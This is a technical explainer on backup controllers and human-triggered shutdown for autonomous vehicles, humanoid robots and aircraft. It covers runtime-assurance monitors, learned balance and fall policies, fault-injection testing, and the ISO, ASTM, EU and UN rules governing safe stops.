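Designers can add capability to the switch, so that it recognises trouble sooner, or to the backup, so that it copes better afterwards. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) improves the switch. A command can be safe in the moment but still make the mission fail, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or using too much fuel. The framework's monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the vehicle would break a driving-safety limit or could no longer complete its mission. The backup then follows the lane and slows down.

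Each method ran 108 simulated trips, with faults injected into the planner's commands. The success rate was 44% with no monitor and 73% with the new monitor. It was also 44% with an ordinary Simplex switch, which never detected that a mission was failing. When the new monitor looked four steps ahead, it intervened five times per trip and 72% of trips succeeded, compared with about 17 interventions and 52% when it looked only one step ahead. But looking four steps ahead also made it reject 8% of acceptable commands, compared with 1% for one step.

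The 30 remaining failures are the most useful result for choosing a backup. The fallback took over in every one but did not prevent the failure. In 24 of them, the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback needs more ability to recover and replan.

That makes sense if the aim is to finish the trip. But an operator who disables the planner because its decisions are no longer trustworthy probably does not want another component to continue the mission. The 24 safety failures are a better argument for improving the fallback, since avoiding a collision in dense traffic matters regardless of who gave the order.

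In *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), the fallback is more complex than the component it replaces. A small learned policy controls a simulated robot arm, and a probe uses the policy's internal signals to estimate the risk that the task will fail. When the risk is high enough, a learned policy about nine times larger takes over temporarily. The small policy failed in 646 of 700 episodes. AEGIS rescued 10.1% of those. When the larger policy took over for a similar share of the time, the rescue rate was 4.6% at moments chosen without the probe and 5.1% at random moments.

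Good timing thus doubled the number of rescues, but nine out of ten failures remained, even though the larger policy controlled 38% of all steps. In a pilot study, the larger policy had succeeded about 95% of the time when it did the whole task alone. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a competent fallback cannot do much if it takes over too late or gives control back too soon. An accurate alarm is not enough either. Chen cites an experiment with language models in which a very accurate failure predictor lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points because its interventions disrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

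AEGIS is a preprint by a single author at a robotics company. Neither of its policies has a safety guarantee, and they run in one process, so a crash would stop them both. More fundamentally, the hand-over passes decision authority from one learned system to another. This may be reasonable when a small model cannot handle a situation, but it does not help an operator who wants the machine to stop making decisions. The larger policy would need its own simple backup that could bring the arm to rest.

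## What if balance itself is learned?

A backup controller for a walking robot has to keep the robot balanced, and in many current humanoids a neural network does the balancing. Engineers train the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good behaviour, such as staying upright. An operator who disabled every learned component would also disable the robot's balance.

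### Layers in current humanoids

The robot maker Figure stacks three learned systems in its latest design. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, System 2 interprets language and sets goals, System 1 turns camera images and touch into target angles for every joint, and System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it follows those targets. System 0 is a 10-million-parameter network that Figure trained in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The original design, described in *Helix*, controlled only the upper body.

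NVIDIA divides the work similarly. Its GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions into movement commands. NVIDIA says a separate whole-body controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, provides the low-level motor control.

| Design | What the upper layers send | What keeps the robot balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 02 | Joint targets, 200 times a second | Learned System 0, 1,000 times a second |
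| GR00T's controllers on a simulated Unitree G1 | Body commands, 50 times a second | Learned policies that set leg and waist targets |
| NVIDIA's SONIC on a real Unitree G1 | A reference motion, 50 times a second | A learned policy, with joint controllers running 500 times a second below it |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device on a real Unitree G1 | Arm targets and walking velocities, 1.6 s at a time | A learned whole-body controller |
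| Gemini Robotics 2 on Apptronik's Apollo 2 | Commands for the whole body | Not stated |

The GR00T figures come from *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, and the SONIC figures from *InterMimicGen* (2026). *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth design.

The last row is the least clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the model controls humanoids "from feet to fingertips", but not whether a separate layer balances the robot. For the smaller on-device version, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends low-level controllers for balance, along with hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

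Most of these designs separate decision authority from control stability, and the upper layer can be exchanged. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a general-purpose AI model directed simulated humanoids by choosing walking velocities or target positions for the pelvis and wrists. Pretrained controllers, which stayed unchanged, coordinated the motion. This boundary suits a hand-over, but the lower layer is learned, whereas the Simplex architecture assumes a small, hand-written controller there.

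### What remains when the top layer stops

If an operator stops only the planner, the balance layer can keep the robot standing as long as it receives a suitable reference. How hard it is to supply that reference depends on what the two layers normally exchange.

In Chen and colleagues' design, the planner sends the legs a walking speed and heading. The backup reference for the legs can therefore be zero velocity and the current heading, whatever the robot was doing before. The switch to the backup must also clear any queued commands. Otherwise, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s that has just received 1.6 s of instructions could cover another 0.8 m.

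Helix 02 sends its balance layer joint angles for the whole body, including the legs. Repeating the last set could make the balance layer hold a pose with one foot in the air. A safe stop would need a stored motion that leads from the current stride to a stable stance, like an emergency trajectory for a car. Figure does not describe such a motion. Stopping only System 2 would not be enough either, because System 1 could keep acting on the last goal it received.

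If the balance layer stops too, a G1 still has its joint controllers. Each one usually applies a torque

τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd q̇

where q is the joint's angle, q* the target angle and q̇ the joint's speed. The first term works like a spring and the second like a damper. This is exactly the kind of small deterministic controller that a backup needs, but it stabilises joints rather than the robot. With fixed targets, it turns the robot into a statue, which topples like the pendulum in the first section.

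### Deterministic but hard to verify

A learned balance controller is deterministic once engineers freeze its parameters and remove any random sampling, apart from rounding differences if the hardware adds numbers in a varying order. Its inputs include any stored history, so a network that reads the last five time steps may respond differently to two identical postures if the robot reached them in different ways.

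Determinism lets investigators replay the sensor log of a fall and reproduce the commands that led to it. It also lets a manufacturer confirm that the network on a robot is the one it tested. But it doesn't show what the network will do in an untested state.

There are too many states to test them all. The tilt, rotation and joint measurements of a G1 with 29 joints come to 63 numbers. Testing only a high and a low value for each would mean 2⁶³ combinations, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. That would take almost 300 years at a billion tests a second, and two values per measurement is far too coarse to assess balance.

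Mathematical tools can sometimes bound a network's output over a region of inputs, which helps prove that a command stays within a motor's limits. Balance is harder to prove because it depends on how the network, the robot's body and the ground interact over hundreds of control cycles, and the forces change abruptly every time a foot lands.

A hand-written controller is not necessarily verifiable. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of code, which may have done more than balance but are too many for anyone to check completely. A useful backup would have to do much less than either System 0 or the code it replaced, for example only stop walking and stand.

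### A classical controller in reserve

For a robot that only has to stay on its feet, engineers can calculate a recoverable set from a simple model. Let x be the horizontal position of the robot's mass and p the point under the foot where the ground pushes back. If the mass stays at a constant height l, then

x″ = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/l)

Define the capture point as ξ = x + x′/ω. Its motion follows

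ξ′ = ω(ξ − p)

The robot can move p by pressing harder with its toes or heel, but p cannot leave the foot. If ξ is beyond the toes, it moves farther away whatever the ankle does, and the robot has to take a step. If ξ is within the foot, a controller can bring the robot to rest without stepping.

With the mass 0.9 m high, ω is 3.3 per second. If the toes reach 12 cm in front of the ankle and the mass is directly above the ankle, the robot can stop without taking a step only at speeds up to 0.12 × 3.3 = 0.4 m/s, or 1.4 km/h. A backup that could only stand would limit the robot to that speed at all times, because the order to disable the planner can come at any moment.

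A backup that can step allows a higher speed but has to act quickly. At 1 m/s, the capture point is 30 cm ahead of the ankle. Even if the robot presses on its toes, the capture point will be 61 cm ahead after 0.3 s and 81 cm ahead after 0.4 s. The other foot has to reach that point, so a 0.1 s delay at the hand-over makes the necessary step 20 cm longer. If the free foot is behind the robot at that moment, it also has farther to travel.

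Engineers can prove these limits for the model, which they can't easily do for a learned controller. The proof leaves out slippery floors, swinging arms, heavy loads and motors that cannot deliver the required torque. A reserve controller with a safety margin wide enough to cover these conditions would make the robot slower and less agile than its learned controller allows. The manufacturer would also have to maintain a second balance system that rarely takes over.

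### A frozen policy as the backup

The alternative is to accept a learned controller as the backup, freeze it and measure how often it succeeds. The backup could be the robot's normal balance layer, but that layer may be able to do much more than stop the robot. NVIDIA's *GEAR-SONIC* describes a single policy for walking, running, crawling, jumping and handling objects. A separate policy trained only to stop the robot would give testers fewer behaviours to examine.

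Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained such a policy to bring a Unitree G1 to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. Their "safe-stoppable envelope" is a probabilistic version of the recoverable set. It contains the states from which the policy has at least a chosen probability of reaching that stance without a fall, a collision or a violation of the joint limits.

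The robot's task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. Sun and colleagues recorded real runs, copied states from them into a simulator and triggered the stop there. In about 35% of the evenly sampled states, the stop ended in a fall or a collision. In most of the failures in this task, the robot's upper body struck something while its feet were still. The policy balanced well but had no information about the robot's surroundings, so moving the arms to the set position could drive them into nearby equipment.

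If the simulation was right, an operator who pressed the button at a random moment would have had about a one in three chance of a bad stop. Leaving the arms where they were might have avoided some of the collisions, but it could also have made balancing harder.

Sun and colleagues trained a second network, the monitor, to recognise unsafe states so that the robot could stop before reaching them. On five new runs of the physical robot, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. If 350 of every 1,000 states are unsafe, the monitor misses 21 of them and raises false alarms in 195 of the 650 safe ones. Its warnings clustered around the moments when the robot picked up or put down the object, so a robot that stopped at every warning might have difficulty finishing its task.

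In simulation, the monitor also recognised fewer unsafe states when floor friction was higher than in training, 74.7% compared with 88.8% normally. High friction can make the robot fall when it stops suddenly, because its foot cannot slip a little.

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can satisfy safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), an industrial reliability grade. For a safety function that rarely has to act, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands. At its most cautious setting, the monitor detected 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but also rejected 38% of safe ones. This is weak support for the claim, because the grade applies to the complete safety function, including its sensors, electronics and development process. On the physical robot, the monitor also missed 5.9% of unsafe states, about six times the SIL 2 limit.

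### Kneeling or sitting down

A robot that kneels or sits can reach a position where it no longer needs to balance. Engineers can check that position with geometry, because a rigid body stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area it rests on.

Take a standing robot whose mass is 0.9 m above the ground and whose toes are 12 cm in front of the mass. As a rigid statue, it tips over once it leans forward by more than

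arctan(0.12/0.9) = 7.6°

If the robot kneels with its center of mass at 0.45 m and has 20 cm of support in front, the limit rises to 24°. It can then switch off its motors, provided that its hips and waist cannot fold without power. Brakes or mechanical stops can hold them in place.

The descent into a kneel is harder to verify. Lowering the mass by 0.45 m at 0.5 m/s takes 0.9 s. A classical or learned stabiliser still has to balance the robot during that time, though not indefinitely, as it would if the robot stayed standing. Kneeling also needs free space. A robot on a staircase or with its arms inside a machine may have to step away before it can kneel, and a kneeling robot may block a passage until someone moves it.

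Designers who do not need legs can avoid the problem by using a stable wheeled base. *InterMimicGen* reports tests with a Dexmate robot that has such a base and needs no learned balance controller.

### A managed fall

If no stabiliser works, the robot will fall, and the only remaining choice is how it falls. Cutting all torque was the worst of the methods tested in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), producing higher accelerations and joint forces than the three methods that actively moved the robot during the fall.

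*Damping mode* is slightly more complicated. It removes the spring term from the joint controller, leaving τ = −Kd q̇. The power that each motor delivers to its joint is then

τ q̇ = −Kd q̇²

which can never be positive. Ignoring delays, this proves that the motors only take energy out of the motion. Few backup controllers come with such a short proof, but this one does nothing to keep the robot on its feet.

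Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, compared damping mode with a learned policy that falls in a way intended to protect the robot. During training, a blow to the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as one to the shins or shoulders. The policy learned to pull in the legs, so that the lower body landed first, and to turn the hands away from the ground. These are the average results from more than 5,000 simulated falls:

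| Response to the fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping mode | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Learned falling policy | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues' headline reductions, 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in joint torque, are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Relative to damping mode, the reductions are 59% and 57%. On a physical G1, the team measured a peak impulse (force multiplied by time) over 100 ms that was 22.1% lower than in damping mode. This is encouraging, but it does not confirm the simulated forces, because a longer blow can have a much lower peak force and almost the same impulse.

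A separate network has to decide when a fall has become unavoidable. One version gave 0.41 s of warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. Because the network makes 50 decisions a second, that error rate would make a stable robot drop to the ground about once every 33 s if each error were independent. Errors tend to cluster, and the test data included deliberate disturbances, so false alarms are probably much rarer in ordinary walking. The network also raised no false alarms when the team gently pushed the real robot.

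When Meng and colleagues changed the walking controller, the falling policy still worked without retraining, but the fall detector needed retraining on the new gait. This weakens one of Simplex's main advantages, that engineers can replace the planner without verifying the switch again.

The policy works only on flat or nearly flat ground, and it protects the robot rather than people. It reads the robot's tilt and joint sensors and has no camera input, so it cannot avoid a person. If a 1.7 m robot topples like a uniform rigid rod, its head reaches the ground at

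√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) = 7.1 m/s (25 km/h)

The robot may hit anyone within 1.7 m as it falls. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 0.6 m in the 0.41 s of warning, so a managed fall is more acceptable in a fenced area than in a kitchen.

Padding still works when the battery and all the software have failed. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes soft protectors for humanoids. The team's tests included pushing over a dancing robot. A learned policy could turn the robot so that the protected parts landed first, but the team says the policy would need more varied training examples to handle a wide range of falls.

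### ISO 25785-1

No published international standard yet covers these choices for industrial robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains in the original proposal that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and that the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026, ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft, an early stage at which the requirements can still change considerably. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a conference that the aim was to publish the standard around May 2028,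 according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards to consider. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the project.

The draft applies only to workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their operations. For household robots, the draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on service robots, whose new edition was also awaiting approval in June 2026. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, manufacturers have to justify their own choice between standing, kneeling and falling, and the final standard may not allow that choice.

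### Why aircraft are easier to stabilise

An aircraft's backup has to keep working until the aircraft lands. But aircraft designers have an advantage over makers of walking robots, because they have well-tested classical methods for keeping an aircraft stable.

Most airliners are naturally stable. If a gust raises the nose, the airflow over the tail tends to push it back. Electronic flight controls add to this stability, and designers can remove those additions in stages when components fail. The simpler sets of rules that remain are called reversionary control laws. The Airbus A320 has three main levels:

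- In *normal law*, the pilot's stick commands a manoeuvre, and the computers move the control surfaces to produce it. They also prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply.
- In *alternate law*, the computers still help to control the aircraft, but some of these protections disappear.
- In *direct law*, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, and the pilot relies largely on the aircraft's natural stability.

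Each level needs less information than the one above it, so it can tolerate more failures. The Boeing 777's secondary controller follows the same principle. A humanoid has no natural stability to rely on when its balance controller is removed.

Natural stability is not essential for a classical controller, however. The F-16 is deliberately unstable in some flight conditions, and a multirotor drone cannot hold its attitude without constant corrections. Both fly with conventional control laws. For a drone that tilts by an angle θ, the basic correction is

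θ″ = −kθ − cθ′

In an ideal model, this returns the drone to level for any positive k and c. Real motors have delays and limited thrust, but engineers can measure both. The air also acts on a drone fairly smoothly, whereas a walking robot's equations change each time a foot touches or leaves the ground. Disabling a drone's learned planner can therefore leave a small, well-understood stabiliser in control.

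The stabiliser still needs commands for where to go. A drone hovering at 100 m will eventually run out of battery, and descending at 2 m/s takes 50 s, during which someone may walk underneath. In an airliner, a pilot makes such decisions, but this can fail, as it did in 2009 on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft reverted to alternate law, which removed its stall protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Alternate law kept responding to the controls as designed, but its commands came from a confused crew.

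## How is a fallback tested, and what do the rules require?

If a vehicle needs its backup controller only once in 100,000 hours, normal driving provides almost no evidence of whether the backup works, so testers have to create the emergencies themselves. Similarly, airline crews rehearse rare failures in simulators because ordinary flights give them so little practice.

### Causing faults on purpose

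Fault injection means deliberately breaking or corrupting part of a running system to see how the rest responds. Testers can crash the planner, but they learn more by injecting faults into the parts it shares with the backup, because one fault there can disable both.

| Shared part | Fault to inject | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Short-circuit the planner's supply | The backup's voltage drops |
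| Clock | Slow the planner's oscillator | The watchdog waits longer than its limit |
| Memory | Make the planner write outside its own area | The stored trajectory changes |
| Network | Flood the wiring with planner messages | The backup's commands arrive late |
| Position | Shift the estimate by half a metre | Neither side notices |
| Steering | Jam one motor | The other cannot hold the vehicle on a bend |
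| Software | Interrupt an update of the planner | The backup does not start |

Testers should also repeat these faults while a hand-over is under way, when the switch and both controllers are all active.

Kodiak's trucks will each carry two of the safety computers that run the fallback, according to Duvallet. A thorough test programme would fail each computer in turn, both while it is in control and while it is on standby. The truck monitors oil level and tyre pressure as well as electronics and software, and its designers have to decide how it should respond to each fault. Tests need to cover those decisions too, because a truck that correctly detects slightly low oil but stops in a motorway lane creates a worse hazard than the low oil.

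Many faults are too dangerous to cause on a road, so engineers use hardware-in-the-loop tests. They connect the real backup computer to a simulator, which supplies artificial sensor signals and calculates how the vehicle would respond to the computer's commands. If each hand-over takes 20 s, the rig can run 10,000 of them in about 56 hours. It reveals late commands that a simulation on an office computer may hide, but it cannot show whether the simulated tyres behave like real ones. Track tests have to check that, and they must start with the vehicle moving under the planner's control, unlike the Safe Halt tests.

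### Hand-overs at random moments

A deliberate order can arrive at any time, so testers should also trigger hand-overs at random times. If 299 random hand-overs all succeed, the true failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 hand-overs without a failure.

Randomly timed tests can still miss a short, dangerous phase of the trip. If a backup always fails during lane changes, and these take up 1% of driving time, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. Testers therefore need a separate series of tests for each difficult phase.

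In real use, an operator usually gives the order because the vehicle is doing something strange, such as drifting towards the edge of its lane. A test programme that samples only normal driving will therefore make the backup look better than it is. Injecting planner errors and giving the order a second or two later would be more realistic.

### Measuring the whole delay

The stopwatch should start when the fault occurs or the person presses the button, and stop when the brakes or steering actually respond. Starting it when the switch notices the fault leaves out what may be the longest part of the delay. Some invented but plausible worst-case figures show how the stages add up:

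| Stage | After a frozen planner | After a remote order |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog runs out, or radio message arrives | 0.30 s | 0.20 s |
| Switch reaches its next cycle | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Backup issues its first command | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Brake pressure builds up | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.60 s | 0.50 s |

At 29 m/s, a truck travels 17 m in 0.6 s. If engineers had calculated the recoverable set with a delay of 0.3 s and the actual delay was 0.6 s, a car at 20 m/s would need 6 m more than the calculation allowed for. The calculation should use the worst measured delay, not the average, and testers should measure it with the processors and the network fully loaded.

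### Faults in an idle backup

Because a backup can fail unnoticed while it is idle, its reliability depends on how often and how thoroughly someone checks it. If faults occur at a constant rate λ and a complete check takes place every T hours, the chance that the backup is already dead at a random moment is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) ≈ λT/2

The approximation holds when λT is small. For a failure rate of 0.00001 an hour and a check every 1,000 hours, the average chance that the backup has failed is about 0.5%. The chance is close to zero just after a check and rises to 1% just before the next one. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, about five would have a failed backup at any given time. Hourly checks reduce the average chance to 0.0005%.

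These figures assume that the check finds every fault. A self-test may confirm that the backup's processor and memory work but miss a corroded connector to the brakes. The following table assumes a service life of 30,000 hours:

| Checks on the backup | Average chance that it is already dead |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Complete check every 1,000 hours | 0.5% |
| Hourly check that finds 90% of faults | 1.5% |
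| The same hourly check, plus a complete one every 1,000 hours | 0.05% |
| Complete check every hour | 0.0005% |

An hourly check that misses a tenth of all faults is worse over the vehicle's life than a complete check every 1,000 hours. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, calls such hidden faults latent. Its strictest grade has a target of at least 90% for a measure of how well the design covers them. The table shows why the remaining 10% still needs an occasional full test.

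The most convincing full test is to use the backup. An operator could let it perform the last stop of the day at the depot, which would test the switch, the wiring and the brakes together. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would produce 1,000 hand-overs a day. Because they would all happen at low speed on familiar ground, they would reveal broken parts more reliably than design errors.

### Dividing a strict requirement

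ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, where ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level and D is the strictest. Below A is QM, or quality management, which means normal development practice with no special safety measures. Developing a large learned planner to ASIL D would be extremely difficult. The standard allows engineers to divide a requirement between two elements, and each can then have a lower grade:

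| Original grade | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

Each element must be able to meet the original requirement on its own, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Engineers must support the claim of independence by analyzing shared causes of failure. A planner and a backup that get their position from the same unchecked source would probably not qualify. Dividing the requirement does not change the limit on random hardware failures for the pair as a whole.

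If one element performs the normal function and another guards it, the standard recommends giving the guard the higher grade. A designer can therefore assign QM to the planner and D to the switch and backup, which matches Sha's argument for simplicity.

Dividing grade D into B and B suits a deliberate shutdown less well. The arrangement is strict because it has two elements, and the shutdown order removes one, so the vehicle depends on a single controller developed to grade B for the rest of the manoeuvre.

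ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it does not apply when a planner works as designed but misjudges a junction. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers such weaknesses.

### Runtime assurance for aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues explain that commercial aviation requires strict safety evidence for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would require one aircraft to fly for about three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years, without a failure.

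ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance, offers another route. ASTM International, a standards body, first published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It describes how to enclose a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify within parts that they can:

- an input manager checks the data that the other safety parts rely on;
- a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with fixed limits;
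- a switch disconnects the complex function if the aircraft is about to break a limit;
- one or more recovery functions then take over.

This is the Simplex architecture with an added check on the inputs, which addresses the kind of sensor fault that triggered MCAS. The practice is voluntary unless an aviation authority or a contract requires it. Engineers still need to design the planner carefully. Hobbs and colleagues stress that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the primary controller and does not replace it.

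### The EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what manufacturers must show to get a fully automated vehicle's driving system approved. The system must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre, the same limit Safe Halt used. The vehicle may leave its stopped state only after self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Both provisions are in Annex II, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, did not change.

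Once the vehicle has stopped, an operator may ask the driving system to move it to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, if the system can still do so safely. This would help a car stranded at a junction. But on a ring road like the one in Wuhan, driving 300 m to an exit at that speed would take three minutes, with faster traffic coming up behind.

### The United Nations regulation

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft rules, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. Countries that object do not have to apply it.

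The new rules use the weaker term *mitigated* risk condition instead of minimal risk condition. Its definition is still under discussion, according to working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. GlobalAutoRegs reports that delegates expect to vote on the guidance document in March.

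Manufacturers therefore have to justify their own choice. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. This flexibility makes sense when a delivery van and a motorway truck need different fallbacks. But a manufacturer could also submit a limited set of hand-over tests and leave the approval authority to decide whether they are enough.

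The reporting requirement also has a gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, notes that manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach the condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. The draft does not define "unsafe" for this purpose. Under that requirement, a car that stopped as intended in the middle lane of a ring road would not count as a failure.

A parallel UN text, for countries such as the United States that use a different approval system, addresses the problem behind the Cruise accident. It requires a vehicle to remain "stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group. This rule would have kept the Cruise car from pulling over, because the car had registered a collision. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some places,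 which is a serious objection on a fast road.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and includes a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US vehicle-safety regulator is still collecting comments on voluntary guidance.

### Disabling the planner by order

Most of these provisions concern faults, collisions or limits that the driving system itself detects. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closest to covering a deliberate order. It requires a technical supervisor, a person who does not have to watch the vehicle continuously but can deactivate its driving function at any time. The vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, and it must do the same if its radio link to the supervisor fails. A network fault could therefore stop many vehicles at once, as one account says happened in Wuhan.

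The German law does not specify which component must carry out the stop. The EU regulation lets an operator deactivate the driving system or request a minimal risk manoeuvre, but only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes an operator. The driving system continues to drive in the meantime. The March 2026 amendment adds a test for automated valet parking in which someone outside a moving car overrides or deactivates the system. The parking function must stay active until deactivation is complete or the car has reached its minimal risk condition, so the system that the person wants to switch off may also perform the stop.

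This wording allows a separate backup. The legal definition of the driving system covers all the hardware and software that together drive the vehicle, so it can include a backup controller. A manufacturer could comply with either a Simplex design or a single program designed to follow a stop command.

The UN draft includes *remote termination*, an order that disables automated driving features until someone rescinds it. In runtime assurance terms, this is a latched switch. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines no other kind of remote intervention. A British working paper lists remote termination as one reason to bring a vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, but leaves open the question of deactivating features after the stop.

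Other proposals for the UN rules concern a driver who asks for control back. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want the driving system to reduce its control gradually and increase it again if the vehicle becomes unsafe. This protects a driver who is not quite ready, but it also gives the planner a way to take control back from a driver who intervened because the planner could no longer be trusted.

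ASTM F3269, ISO 26262 and ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, do not explicitly require that a person can disable the planner while an independent controller keeps the machine stable. ASTM F3269 covers responses to a safety limit, and ISO 26262 covers responses to malfunctions.

An approval authority could check for this with one extra test. While the vehicle was taking a bend at full speed, the tester would give the order and simultaneously cut the power to the planner's computer. A vehicle with a separate backup should stop in its lane, while one that relied on the planner to shut itself down would have nothing to steer it.
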